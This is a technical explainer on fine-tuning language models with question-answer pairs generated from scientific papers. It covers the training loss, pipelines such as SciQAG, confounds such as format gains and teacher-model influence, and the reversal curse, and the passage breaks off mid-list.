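# Fine-Tuning Language Models on Question-Answer Pairs Generated from Scientific Papers

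## What the training data is and what a higher score can mean

Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs generated from scientific papers is a way to adapt a language model to a scientific field. A language model called the teacher model receives the text of a paper and writes questions and answers about it. Researchers train another model on pairs from many papers and compare its scores on science tests before and after the training. In *SciQAG*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated 188,042 pairs from 22,743 papers in the physical sciences. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) reviews more than 270 datasets of all kinds for training scientific models.

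A model may score higher after such training because it has learned the science in the papers. But the score can also rise because the model now outputs facts it had already learned, writes its answers in a form the scoring program can parse, or has adjusted to the test. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

### From next-token prediction to fine-tuning

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in turn across an enormous body of text. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company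 Thinking Machines, puts the amount of pretraining text for today's leading models at tens of trillions of tokens. The procedure doesn't distinguish tokens that carry facts from other tokens, so the model learns a fact such as the melting point of gallium in the same way it learns grammar and style.

Continued pretraining applies this procedure to an existing model, using a narrower body of text such as the papers of one field. For example, *KItCAT* (2026) trains an existing model on the running text of documents by next-token prediction, then tests it with questions about those documents.

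Supervised fine-tuning replaces the running text with prompts and the desired responses. Here the prompt is the question and the response is the answer. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the answer given the question, as Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes it. For one pair with question *q* and answer tokens *a*₁ to *a*_T, this is

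$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Suppose the right answer is "The cubic form" and the untrained model gives a probability of 0.05 to "The", 0.1 to "cubic" and 0.8 to "form". With natural logarithms, the loss is 3.00 + 2.30 + 0.22, or about 5.5. Now suppose the model learns only that answers in this dataset begin at once, without a greeting or a repetition of the question, so that the probability of "The" rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes. The loss falls by more than half, to about 2.6, although "cubic" is no more probable than before. The formula does not distinguish between tokens that reflect the answer format and tokens that carry facts. A model usually learns the format faster because there is so little of it to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes a fast early drop in the loss as a model acquires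 the answer format, followed by slower improvement in the content of the answers.

The sum includes only the answer tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes this as a multiplier of 1 for each answer token and 0 for every other token. The model uses the question to compute the probability of each answer token, but the training does nothing to make the question's own words more probable. If a pair names an additive in the question and its effect in the answer, it trains the model to produce the effect from the name, but not the name from the effect.

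The usual reason for leaving the question out of the loss is that a model should learn to answer questions, not write them. But *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) warns that giving the response full weight can make a model overfit to common response patterns. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that when the training answers were short, giving the prompt a small weight, between 0.01 and 0.5 of the normal one, improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests.

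Both kinds of further training can either change all of a model's weights or train only a small addition to them, as LoRA does. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with *W* + γ*BA*, where γ is a constant and only *B* and *A* change during training. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and thin matrices of width 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, but fell behind once a dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. A LoRA may therefore be too small to store the contents of twenty thousand papers, even though almost any LoRA can learn an answer format.

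### One passage in three forms

The passage below is invented. It concerns LLZO, a ceramic that battery researchers study as a solid electrolyte.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Running text | Undoped LLZO is tetragonal at room temperature and conducts lithium ions poorly. We replaced a tenth of the zirconium with tantalum. X-ray diffraction showed that the doped ceramic kept its cubic form on cooling, and its conductivity rose sixtyfold. |
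| Open-ended pair | *Question:* Which crystal form of LLZO does tantalum doping stabilise at room temperature? *Answer:* The cubic form. |
| Multiple-choice item | *Question:* Which crystal form of LLZO does tantalum doping stabilise at room temperature? (A) tetragonal (B) cubic (C) hexagonal (D) monoclinic. *Answer:* B |

In continued pretraining, the loss is computed on every token of the running text, including "X-ray diffraction showed". With the open-ended pair, it is computed on only the three words of the answer, and the sixtyfold rise in conductivity is left out unless the teacher model writes another pair about it. With the multiple-choice item, the loss covers only a single letter. The word "cubic" is now in the text excluded from the loss, and a model can lower its loss by getting better at choosing letters.

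The question also has to make sense to someone who has never seen the paper. *MSQA* (2025), a set of graduate-level questions on materials science, instructs its question-writing model to base each question on the supplied section of the paper but make it answerable without that section. "Which form did the doped sample keep?" would fail because someone without the paper can't tell which sample it refers to.

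That requirement follows from how such models are tested. A closed-book question comes without source text, so the model must answer from its weights, while an open-book question comes with the relevant passage in the prompt. Any competent model can find "cubic" in the LLZO passage if the prompt includes it, whether or not its weights hold the fact. A rise in open-book scores is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned from the papers. This section concerns closed-book scores, which can rise for four reasons.

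### Four sources of a higher score

Take a model that fails the LLZO question before training and passes it afterwards. Any of these histories would produce the same extra point.

| Source of the gain | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gain | "Tetragonal", however the question is worded, and also when the model has to complete the paper's own sentence | "Cubic" |
| Access gain | "Cubic" when completing the paper's sentence, but "tetragonal" in reply to the question | "Cubic" in both cases |
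| Format gain | "Tantalum favours the cubic structure", where the scoring program accepts only a letter | "B" |
| Calibration to the test | "A", the model's usual choice when no option stands out | "B", the new usual choice, because B is right more often on this test |

Whether a gain counts as knowledge or as access depends on how we define having a fact. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses the simplest definition, in which a fact is a question with its answer and the model has the fact if it answers correctly. By that standard, the access gain in the table is new knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests. A model *encodes* a fact if it can produce it when given the original source text up to the point where the fact appears. It *knows* the fact only if it can also answer four questions about it, two in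 each direction, without the source. Both tests require the model to be right in more than half of its graded attempts.

One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from the model. Nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia, though, and a measurement from a little-cited materials paper is more likely to be missing altogether. But if a paper was already online when the model's pretraining data was collected, a higher score after fine-tuning could plausibly reflect access gain, meaning that the model got better at recalling facts it had already encoded.

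A small controlled experiment shows that a model can learn a fact in one wording and fail to produce it in another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a model on the capitals of fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". One copy had earlier been trained on other countries in five different wordings, the other on plain statements only. Both completed the plain statement almost perfectly. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy with varied training gave the right capital 97.7% of the time and the other copy 0.0%. The detailed results come from a model of 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but the contrast also appeared in other model families.

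There is a continuum between facts a model lacks and facts it has but can't easily retrieve. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model on pairs of medical terms and their code numbers, and found that it learned a pair faster when the pretrained model already weakly associated the two. Fine-tuning may therefore be raising an existing probability, and right-or-wrong scoring doesn't show the increase until the answer becomes correct. *Autolearn* (2026) reports gains at both ends of the continuum after training on question-answer pairs. The model's success rate rose to 80% on a question about morning sickness that it already sometimes answered correctly, and from near zero to 54% on a question about graphene. The paper interprets the graphene result as learning from scratch. That is plausible, but Jang and colleagues also saw near-zero scores on one wording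 of facts that their model completed almost perfectly in another.

Format gain requires no change in the answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a model that ends its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and is marked wrong because the scoring program searches only for an answer inside a special box command. After training, the model puts the same B in the box and gets the point. Lyu rescored the stored outputs of four pairs of models with a program that recognised either form, and 82% of the reported gain on general multiple-choice tests disappeared. Those models had been trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and a larger pair with another training recipe showed almost no format gain. The 82% figure does not carry over to training on question-answer pairs, which is a different kind of training, but that training can also raise scores by changing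 only the format of the answers.

Calibration to the test is harder to spot, because the answers do change. Small models often strongly favour A, and removing that bias lets a weak preference for the right option determine the answer. Swapping one favourite letter for another gains nothing if the right letters are spread evenly. Calibration also includes learning when to commit to an answer. A model that replies that the crystal form depends on the preparation scores nothing, but it would sometimes be right if it always named a form. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed how much familiarity with a kind of test can raise scores. Among 56 models, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, than older models with the same amount of pretraining computation.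 The lead disappeared when they fine-tuned all the models on the same 100,000 or so multiple-choice examples from other tests. It also disappeared when they removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the written-out answers. The newer models were better at multiple choice but, on this evidence, did not know more.

### Accuracy and parse failures

One part of the format gain yields to simple arithmetic. A parse failure is an output from which the scoring program cannot extract an answer. If parse failures count as wrong, then

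accuracy = share of parseable answers × accuracy on the parseable answers

Wan and colleagues tested two versions of LLaMA on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, after further training both on SciQ's own examples. The original model scored 89.5%, and the version first trained on their question-answer pairs scored 90.4%. Parse failures fell from 4.1% to 1.7%. If those failures counted as wrong, the identity gives an accuracy on parseable answers of 93.3% (89.5 divided by 0.959) for the original model and 92.0% (90.4 divided by 0.983) for the other. With 1,000 test questions, a drop of that size could be chance, but there is no sign of better answers, and the fall in parse failures is enough to explain the whole gain.

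The identity has limits. The parseable answers before and after training do not cover the same questions, so if the model's parse failures before training were mainly on hard questions, its accuracy on the rest overstated its ability. Leaving parse failures out of the count does not fix this, because a scoring program that may skip items can raise its accuracy by skipping difficult ones. Lyu therefore counts every unread answer as wrong. Open-ended answers have no letter to extract, so Wan and colleagues had a language model grade them from 1 to 5 for completeness, accuracy and reasonableness. With this method, a fuller or tidier answer can earn a better grade without any parse failure to reveal the change.

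### What each gain costs

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it the answer format, but sometimes a prompt is enough to do this. *OraclePhys* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on structural mechanics, included a test that asked for rankings, which some of the models had never produced in training. Two of the trained models' results fell below those of the untrained model, but adding two worked examples at the top of the prompt removed both deficits. The model that had trained on rankings kept a wide lead, as one would expect if the lead came from something other than format.

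When prompting isn't enough to give a model a certain style, a small training set usually is. *LIMA* (2023), an influential paper, used 1,000 examples to teach a pretrained model the style of an assistant, on the hypothesis that the model already had nearly all the knowledge it needed. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) compared teaching style with teaching facts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. After the model was trained on 500 to 700 sample conversations in a given tone, an evaluator matched its replies to the right tone 96.3% of the time. After training on 259 Wikipedia articles about events too recent to be in its original training data, it answered 11% of questions about them correctly. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the tone was taught with conversations and the facts with running text, and the same study found that question-answer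 pairs work better for teaching facts.

Access may also be easy to gain. When Jang and colleagues repeated their experiment with earlier practice that gave every country the wrong capital, the model still answered 63.9% of the list entries about the new countries correctly. The practice had taught it how to respond to that kind of request, and the practice facts did not have to be true for this to work.

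A model cannot learn a paper's facts from question-answer pairs that do not contain them. Laboratories run thousands of papers through a teacher model and check the output so that the fine-tuned model will learn those facts. If its higher score comes only from learning the answer format, a few hundred pairs about cooking might have produced the same gain, so the more careful experiments include a comparison model trained on pairs about another subject.

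## How a language model turns papers into question-answer pairs

Writing question-answer pairs by hand is slow. After two weeks of training, six annotators produced the 1,400 pairs in TechQA, a set of technical-support questions about IBM products. In *Automatic Dataset Generation for Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Tasks* (2025), a small language model generated 55,179 pairs from 11,960 of IBM's support documents. Wan and colleagues' SciQAG pipeline does the same for research papers, and they published their prompts, so readers can follow the process step by step.

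### From 426 papers to 22,743

Wan and colleagues collected papers in materials science, chemistry, physics and energy as plain text. They gave 426 of them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, using instructions they had refined with domain experts. GPT-4 wrote ten question-answer pairs for each paper, 4,260 in all. The researchers used these seed pairs to train Vicuna, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. Each training example had the instructions and a paper's full text as the prompt, and GPT-4's set of pairs as the desired response. The trained Vicuna was a cheap substitute for GPT-4, and they ran it on 22,743 papers from 24 fields.

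For each paper, the fine-tuned Vicuna first lists 15 keywords, which tie the questions to the paper's subject matter, and then writes ten pairs. The instructions call for varied questions, specific data in the answers, and wording that makes sense without the paper, and they rule out simple or definitional questions. Wan and colleagues contrast this with a simpler method, in which GPT-3.5 receives one paragraph at a time and writes five questions about it. One of its questions was "What is being discussed in this paragraph?", which is useless as a closed-book question.

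The instructions don't always work. For a paper on diabetic rats, one set of ten pairs includes questions about what type 1 diabetes is, what metabolomics does for healthcare, and what roles the Cori cycle and the acetate switch play in metabolism. Most of this was probably in the pretraining data of the student model (the model that trains on the pairs). Such pairs might help it recall the facts or format its answers, but they can add little knowledge. A teacher model that reads one paper at a time is also poorly equipped to identify the new facts, because judging what is new in an article usually requires comparing it with the existing literature, as *Question-Answer Extraction from Scientific Articles Using Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

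### Ratings, filters and checks

Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate generated pairs on five criteria. The prompts in their paper specify a scale of 1 to 3 for each.

| Rating | What GPT-4 receives | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Paper and questions | The question concerns information in the paper |
| Agnosticism | Questions only | The question does not depend on the paper's figures, tables or specific experimental set-up |
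| Completeness | Paper, questions and answers | The answer covers every part of the question, using the paper's details |
| Accuracy | Paper, questions and answers | The paper supports every claim in the answer |
| Reasonableness | Paper and answers | The answer is logically consistent |

These ratings were used to filter only the test set, which shrank by 29%, from 12,000 pairs to 8,531. A much simpler filter removed training pairs containing phrases such as "this paper" and "this study", which cut the training set by 17%, from 215,430 pairs to 179,511. The two filtered sets make up the 188,042 published pairs. If the two sets were of similar quality before filtering, the training set still contains at least 26,000 pairs that the ratings-based filter would have removed.

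The losses varied by field. In mathematical physics, 257 of 500 test pairs remained, compared with 391 of 500 in applied physics, perhaps because it is hard to ask about one step in a derivation without the rest. The phrase filter's search for "this paper" and "this study" would miss two of the sample questions that Wan and colleagues print, one ending "as discussed in the paper" and the other "in the study".

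Two automatic checks test the content of the answers. The simpler one searches the source paper for every number in an answer, and it found 99.15% of them. This is good evidence that the generator rarely invents numbers. But only 27.29% of the answers contain a number, and an answer that gives one sample's conductivity as another's would pass.

The other check estimates how much of each paper the answers cover. A program compares each answer with every sentence of the paper and marks the 15% of sentences closest to it in meaning. It then cuts the paper into ten equal parts and counts how many contain a marked sentence. On average, 78.6% of the parts did. The program marks 15% of the sentences even for an answer that draws on only one, so this figure doesn't measure what share of the paper's facts the answers contain. In a paper of 200 sentences, 30 sentences chosen at random would fall in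 9.7 of the ten parts on average, so the 78.6% means that the answers tend to cluster in certain parts of the paper.

GPT-4's ratings may also be biased. In an early comparison, GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning scored higher than the fine-tuned Vicuna, and Wan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 gives higher ratings to text from its own family of models.

SciQAG requires ten pairs from every paper, even if the paper has fewer than ten facts worth asking about. The generator for the IBM documents instead writes up to ten questions about each document and answers each one in response to a separate prompt, where it can reply that the document contains no answer. After unanswerable and unrelated pairs were removed, an average of 4.6 pairs per document remained.

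### What the pairs leave out

The ten answers about the diabetic rats total about 450 words, while a research paper usually runs to several thousand, so the questions leave out most of a paper's content.

Question-answer pairs often leave out experimental conditions even when they cover the finding. In the invented passage about LLZO, the researchers replaced a tenth of the zirconium with tantalum, but the pair asks only which crystal form tantalum doping stabilises. A student learns "the cubic form" but not how much tantalum it takes. The agnosticism rating may make this worse, since its prompt tells GPT-4 to look for references to "specific experimental setups". This is meant to catch questions that make no sense without the paper, but it could also lower the score of a question that states the temperature and composition.

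A condition can also end up in a different pair from the result it applies to. One answer about the rats states that their blood glucose exceeded 200 mg/dl after four days. Another gives the increase in the glucose they excreted, without the number of days. A reader of the paper would connect the two, but each pair is normally a separate training example, so the student is trained on the second answer without the information in the first.

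The question-answer pairs also lose information about uncertainty. The instructions specify concise, data-rich answers but don't mention error bars, sample sizes or the authors' doubts. The answer about excreted glucose gives a single multiple, without the number of rats or how much the results varied between them.

The generator receives plain text without figures, so it can't write a pair about a curve that the text never describes. Tables may survive as rows of numbers, depending on the conversion, but the instructions forbid questions that refer to them. In *SciEGQA*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that the mixture of text and visual material in scientific documents makes it particularly hard to locate the evidence for an answer.

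### Faithful answers that are false

An accuracy rating measures agreement with the paper. If the paper is wrong, or later work has overturned it, a faithful pair teaches the model an error. Wan and colleagues warn that a perfect score on all five ratings does not guarantee a factual answer. A more common problem is probably that a finding holds only under the conditions of one experiment.

For example, the answer about excreted glucose states that diabetic rats excreted nearly 7,500 times as much glucose as healthy ones. The researchers had made the rats diabetic by injecting them with streptozotocin, a drug that destroys insulin-producing cells. *2-Hydrazinoquinoline as a Derivatization Agent for LC-MS-Based Metabolomic Investigation of Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, which used the same drug, found no glucose in its animals' urine before the injection and a steady rise afterwards. The multiple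 therefore depends on the day of the measurement and, because healthy rats excrete almost no glucose, on how small an amount the instrument can detect.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on timing. In the same study, the level of α-ketoglutaric acid rose at first and then fell below that of the control animals. If one paper reported samples from the first day and another reported samples from a later week, a teacher model asked how streptozotocin affects α-ketoglutaric acid in urine would write "it rises" from the first paper and "it falls" from the second. Both answers would be accurate, but a student trained on both pairs would have no way to tell when each applies. *Anti-Diabetic Activity and Metabolic Changes Induced by Andrographis paniculata Plant Extract* lists timing, diet, age and the choice of animal model as possible reasons why studies of this kind disagree.

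The same weakness can affect a test whose correct answers come from generated pairs. A model gets credit for repeating one paper's result and may get no credit for giving the answer that holds more generally.

### Linking each pair to its evidence

Some newer generators store the evidence for each pair so that a reader can check it. They first build a knowledge graph, a network of facts stored as triples. Each triple consists of two things and the relation between them, such as "tantalum doping – stabilises – cubic LLZO". *AutoQG* (Hu, 2026) divides the work among three agents, which are language models with separate tasks. The first extracts triples, using a fixed scheme of concepts and relations and different prompts for different sections of a paper. The second evaluates the triples and has them refined where necessary. The third follows a path through the graph and writes a pair, which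 it stores with the path and the supporting passages. From more than 4,000 papers, AutoQG produced 243,000 triples and over 20,000 pairs. Hu released the pairs as a benchmark, along with a harder subset of about 7,000 questions.

A path through several triples can also yield a multi-hop question, which a model can answer only by combining two or more facts. Such a question is wrong if any of its facts is wrong. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which describes a test for AI systems that do scientific work, allows a two-step question only if both links independently have strong evidence.

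Extraction with this kind of checking can be very accurate. Latecki (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, reports that 98.96% of the 23,327 triples from 2,000 papers were correct after validation. That is fewer than 12 triples per paper, so the extraction must have left out much of each paper. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation*, extracted far more. They generated 411,409 single-fact pairs from 8,211 biomedical papers, or about 50 per paper, compared with the roughly eight that SciQAG kept. They then used shared keywords to find related papers and combined pairs from them into 13,672 multi-hop questions.

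Evidence links make it much easier to catch claims that the teacher model made up, but they help less with the problem of the diabetic rats. A supporting sentence shows that the paper makes the claim, not that the claim is true, and a bare triple doesn't record the dose or the day.

### Questions of graded difficulty

Another way to improve a generator is to control what kinds of question it writes. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, where they had GPT-4 write two sets of question-answer pairs from German statutes. For the ordinary set, they used a single prompt to request questions that arise naturally from a section of the law. For the graded set, they used a separate prompt for each of four difficulty levels.

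Section 857 of the German Civil Code, for instance, reads in full: "Possession passes to the heir." The ordinary prompt produced a question about which provision governs the inheritance of possession. The level 1 question asks what happens to a person's possessions after death. At level 2, a client who has inherited from a brother asks whether to wait for the court, without naming any law. The level 3 question describes a dispute over valuables that an acquaintance has taken from a dead tenant's flat, and the level 4 question requires combining several sections. The student model is therefore trained on the same provision in several wordings, which affects whether it can recall the provision later.

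GPT-4 also reviewed the graded pairs and rejected those that were unanswerable, unsupported or repetitive, which reduced 31,777 pairs to 23,905. It rejected 37% of the level 3 pairs but none of the 441 at level 4. The lack of rejections at level 4 is surprising, since those questions span several sections and should be the hardest to get right. The review prompt deals with pairs from a single clause, so it may not have suited level 4 pairs.

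Bashir and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) on each set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, ordinary pairs | Llama, graded pairs | Gemma, untrained | Gemma, ordinary pairs | Gemma, graded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, legal web documents | 43.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 | 38.7 | 41.8 | 54.5 |
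| Open-ended, Civil Code | 39.2 | 37.6 | 59.2 | 36.8 | 46.6 | 76.4 |
| Multiple choice, legal web documents | 60.9 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 71.2 |
| Multiple choice, Civil Code | 64.0 | 64.2 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 75.1 |

Ordinary pairs lowered Llama's open-ended accuracy by up to 7.6 points, while pairs graded by difficulty raised every score for both models. So the way a teacher model writes its questions can determine whether training helps or harms. The difficulty levels may not be the reason for the improvement, though, because the graded set was also 50% larger than the ordinary one and was the only one reviewed. Ordinary pairs did not harm both models, since Gemma improved on open-ended questions after training on them.

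The largest gain, Gemma's 39.6 points on open-ended questions about the Civil Code, is also the hardest to attribute to new knowledge. Bashir and colleagues excluded the sections of the Code used for testing from the training data, so Gemma can hardly have learned those provisions from the pairs. It may have become better at recalling law it had already learned, at applying a provision to a case, or at writing answers in the form that GPT-4.1, the grader, scores highly. Gemma gained 8.1 points on multiple-choice questions about the Code, where the form of the answer matters less.

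Law also suits this method because a statute is the authority on what the law is, whereas a scientific paper is only evidence about its subject. An answer faithful to a statute is therefore normally true for as long as the statute is in force.

### What the teacher model adds

Section 857 is one short sentence, but GPT-4's answers include statements that are not in it. At level 2, GPT-4 tells the client that there is no need to wait for court proceedings. At level 3, it adds that the heir possesses the valuables even without having physically taken them. GPT-4 either inferred these statements or drew them from other legal texts, although it was instructed to use only the statute.

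A generated answer mixes the source's content with the teacher model's own knowledge, reasoning and style, so a student trained on such answers may improve by imitating the teacher, even if it learns nothing from the source. The student's score alone cannot rule out this teacher-model confound. In SciQAG, Vicuna learned from GPT-4's pairs and the student, LLaMA, learned from Vicuna's, so GPT-4's influence reached the student through Vicuna. Grading can add to the confound. When GPT-4 writes the training answers and GPT-4.1 grades the student, as in the German study, the student may score higher just for resembling GPT-4. Imitation does not guarantee a better score, though, since GPT-4 also wrote the ordinary pairs that made Llama worse.

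One way to reduce the confound is to have a model write its own training data. In *KEFT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had small models extract short statements of knowledge from a text, write questions about each statement, and then answer them with the statement provided. In some of their experiments, Vicuna both wrote the pairs and was trained on them, so it had no stronger teacher to imitate. A gain could still come from access to the text or from the question-answer format.

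In a more direct control, the researchers put the same questions to the same teacher model without the source text, then train a second copy of the student on those answers. Any improvement in the second student over the untrained model comes from the teacher and from practice in answering questions. If the first student improves more, the extra improvement probably comes from the papers. In the LLZO example, a teacher whose training covered some battery chemistry might answer "the cubic form" without the paper, but it could give the sixtyfold rise in conductivity only by chance.

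Wan and colleagues measured their student model's gain over LLaMA before fine-tuning. Bashir and colleagues compared two sets of pairs, but GPT-4 wrote both with the statute in its prompt. Neither comparison separates the effect of the source text from the effect of the teacher model.

The questions used in the control still come from the paper and reveal part of its content. For example, asking which form tantalum stabilises implies that it stabilises one. Without the paper, the teacher may also write vaguer or incorrect answers, and training on those could make the second student perform worse. Researchers should therefore match the two sets of answers for length and form, and report how often the teacher was right without the paper.

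The papers may also have been in the teacher's pretraining data. This is likely for well-known work, and an early version of SciQAG used the 4,000 most cited papers in each field. The teacher could then state many of the papers' findings from memory, and the two students might score equally well. Equal scores would mean that this teacher could have taught the same facts without being given the papers, though the facts might still have been new to the student.

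## How facts are stored by training on question-answer pairs

Training on the LLZO pair raises the probability of "cubic" after one particular question: "Which crystal form of LLZO does tantalum doping stabilise at room temperature?" A chemist who needs the fact might ask for it differently:

- in other words: "What happens to the structure of LLZO when tantalum replaces some of the zirconium?"
- in reverse: "Which dopant keeps LLZO cubic at room temperature?"
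- as a step in a chain of reasoning: "Would undoped or tantalum-doped LLZO make the better battery electrolyte?"

None of these questions enters into the loss, so the model gets better at them only if what it learns from the training question carries over. Experiments with invented facts show that question-answer pairs can teach a model new facts, and that the model can often still answer when the question is reworded. Models can rarely answer the reverse question, and they use the new facts poorly in reasoning.

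Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, give a reason to expect some carry-over from documents to questions. In next-token prediction, each token is the label for the words before it. In the sentence "Elon Musk was raised in South Africa", "South" is the label for "Elon Musk was raised in". The question "Where did Elon Musk grow up?" needs the same label for a different input, much as an image classifier trained on one photograph of a cat has to recognise another. To test this idea, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 invented biographies. They tracked how often it correctly predicted the first token of a fact, both within the biography and after questions it had never seen. Accuracy on the questions rose along with accuracy on the biographies, and it rose much further when each biography came in three paraphrases,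 which gave the model several examples of each fact.

### Biographies of invented people

A model can recite a text and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A six-sentence biography gave these five facts and the city of the employer's headquarters. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies, so the models had no other source for the facts. They then fine-tuned the models on question-answer pairs for half of the people and asked the same six questions about the other half.

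The pairs taught the models how to answer such questions but contained nothing about the people in the test, so they could produce an access gain but no knowledge gain. The size of the access gain depended on the form of the biographies. The instalment of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) on knowledge manipulation reports that the fine-tuned model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly with one biography per person. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, it answered more than 96.6% correctly. Larger models, longer pretraining and other fine-tuning settings did not fix the poor results of models that had seen only one biography of each person.

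In one sample biography, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied at MIT and majored in communications, in that order. If the order never changes, the model can predict her major from the combination of birth date, home town and university that comes before it, and nothing in the training forces it to connect the major with her name. Those details are missing from a question, which supplies only her name. When the sentences come in many orders, the name is the only cue that always comes before the major, so the model has to use it.

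Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation with probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the model's internal activations. When the model had been trained on varied biographies of each person, a probe could predict the person's details from the activations at their name. With only one biography per person, the information was spread across the other words of the text.

Later fine-tuning did not repair this, but earlier training can prevent it. In Jang and colleagues' experiment with fictional capitals, the successful copy of the model had been trained on varied wordings of other facts before it learned the new ones. Similarly, when Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of the people varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the people who still had just one. Mixing question-answer pairs into the biography training from the start helped too, with 86.6% accuracy even when each person had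 a single biography.

The 9.7% is probably close to a worst case. The models were pretrained only on these biographies, while an ordinary model's pretraining data includes millions of facts in many wordings and plenty of examples of questions being answered. But a measurement reported in a single sentence of one materials paper is in much the same position as Anya Forger's major. Training on a question-answer pair could help with such a fact because only the question comes before the answer, so the training directly strengthens the link from question to answer that a closed-book test relies on.

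### The reversal curse

Paraphrasing a fact in the training data does not help a model recall it in reverse if every paraphrase keeps the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, which was already an older OpenAI model, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set had 30 facts with the name first, and another had 30 with the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. They then tested the model on the facts in both directions, using prompts that had not appeared in the training.

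| Order in training | Test in the same order | Test in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 96.7% result is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model new facts and that the model can still recall them when the wording changes. The 50.0% result is lower partly because scoring required an exact match, which is harder for a long description than for a name.

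In the reverse direction, from description to name, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data, so training had not made the right name even slightly more likely. Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes, another model family, a much larger dataset, and extra training facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these helped. Writing the facts as questions and answers did not help either. A model can easily work out the reverse when the original statement is in its prompt, so the models did not lack the necessary logic.

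The same effect seems to occur with facts learned in pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. They did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they treat this result as tentative.

Later work found that the effect depends on the training procedure. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names and similar phrases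 intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Standard fine-tuning on question-answer pairs uses neither the modified method nor reversed text.

A simpler solution is for the teacher model to write a second pair that reverses the question. This works well for Daphne Barrington, since only one person directed the film. In science, the reversed question often has more than one answer. For example, several dopants might keep LLZO cubic, but a teacher model that reads one paper at a time would write a pair with "tantalum" as the only answer.

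### Which facts fine-tuning teaches

Berglund and colleagues tested a small number of facts, all of one kind. Zhao and colleagues ran much broader tests on two larger models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They wanted to explain why teaching a tone of voice had a 96.3% success rate, while teaching recent events from Wikipedia articles had a rate of 11%. The articles were about sport and weather, and a typical test question was what the heat index had been in a Philippine town on a certain day.

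These two tasks differ in several ways at once. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone amounts to about 5 bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers. The tone test also had the same format as its training data, and the Wikipedia test did not. To separate these factors, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned nearly 700 models and gave each one six kinds of test, for a total of about 4,000 experiments. They varied five things:

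- the number of facts: 20, 200 or 4,000
- the kind of fact: numerical, categorical (such as which fossil occurs alongside another) or emotional (such as how a baker feels when the dough rises)
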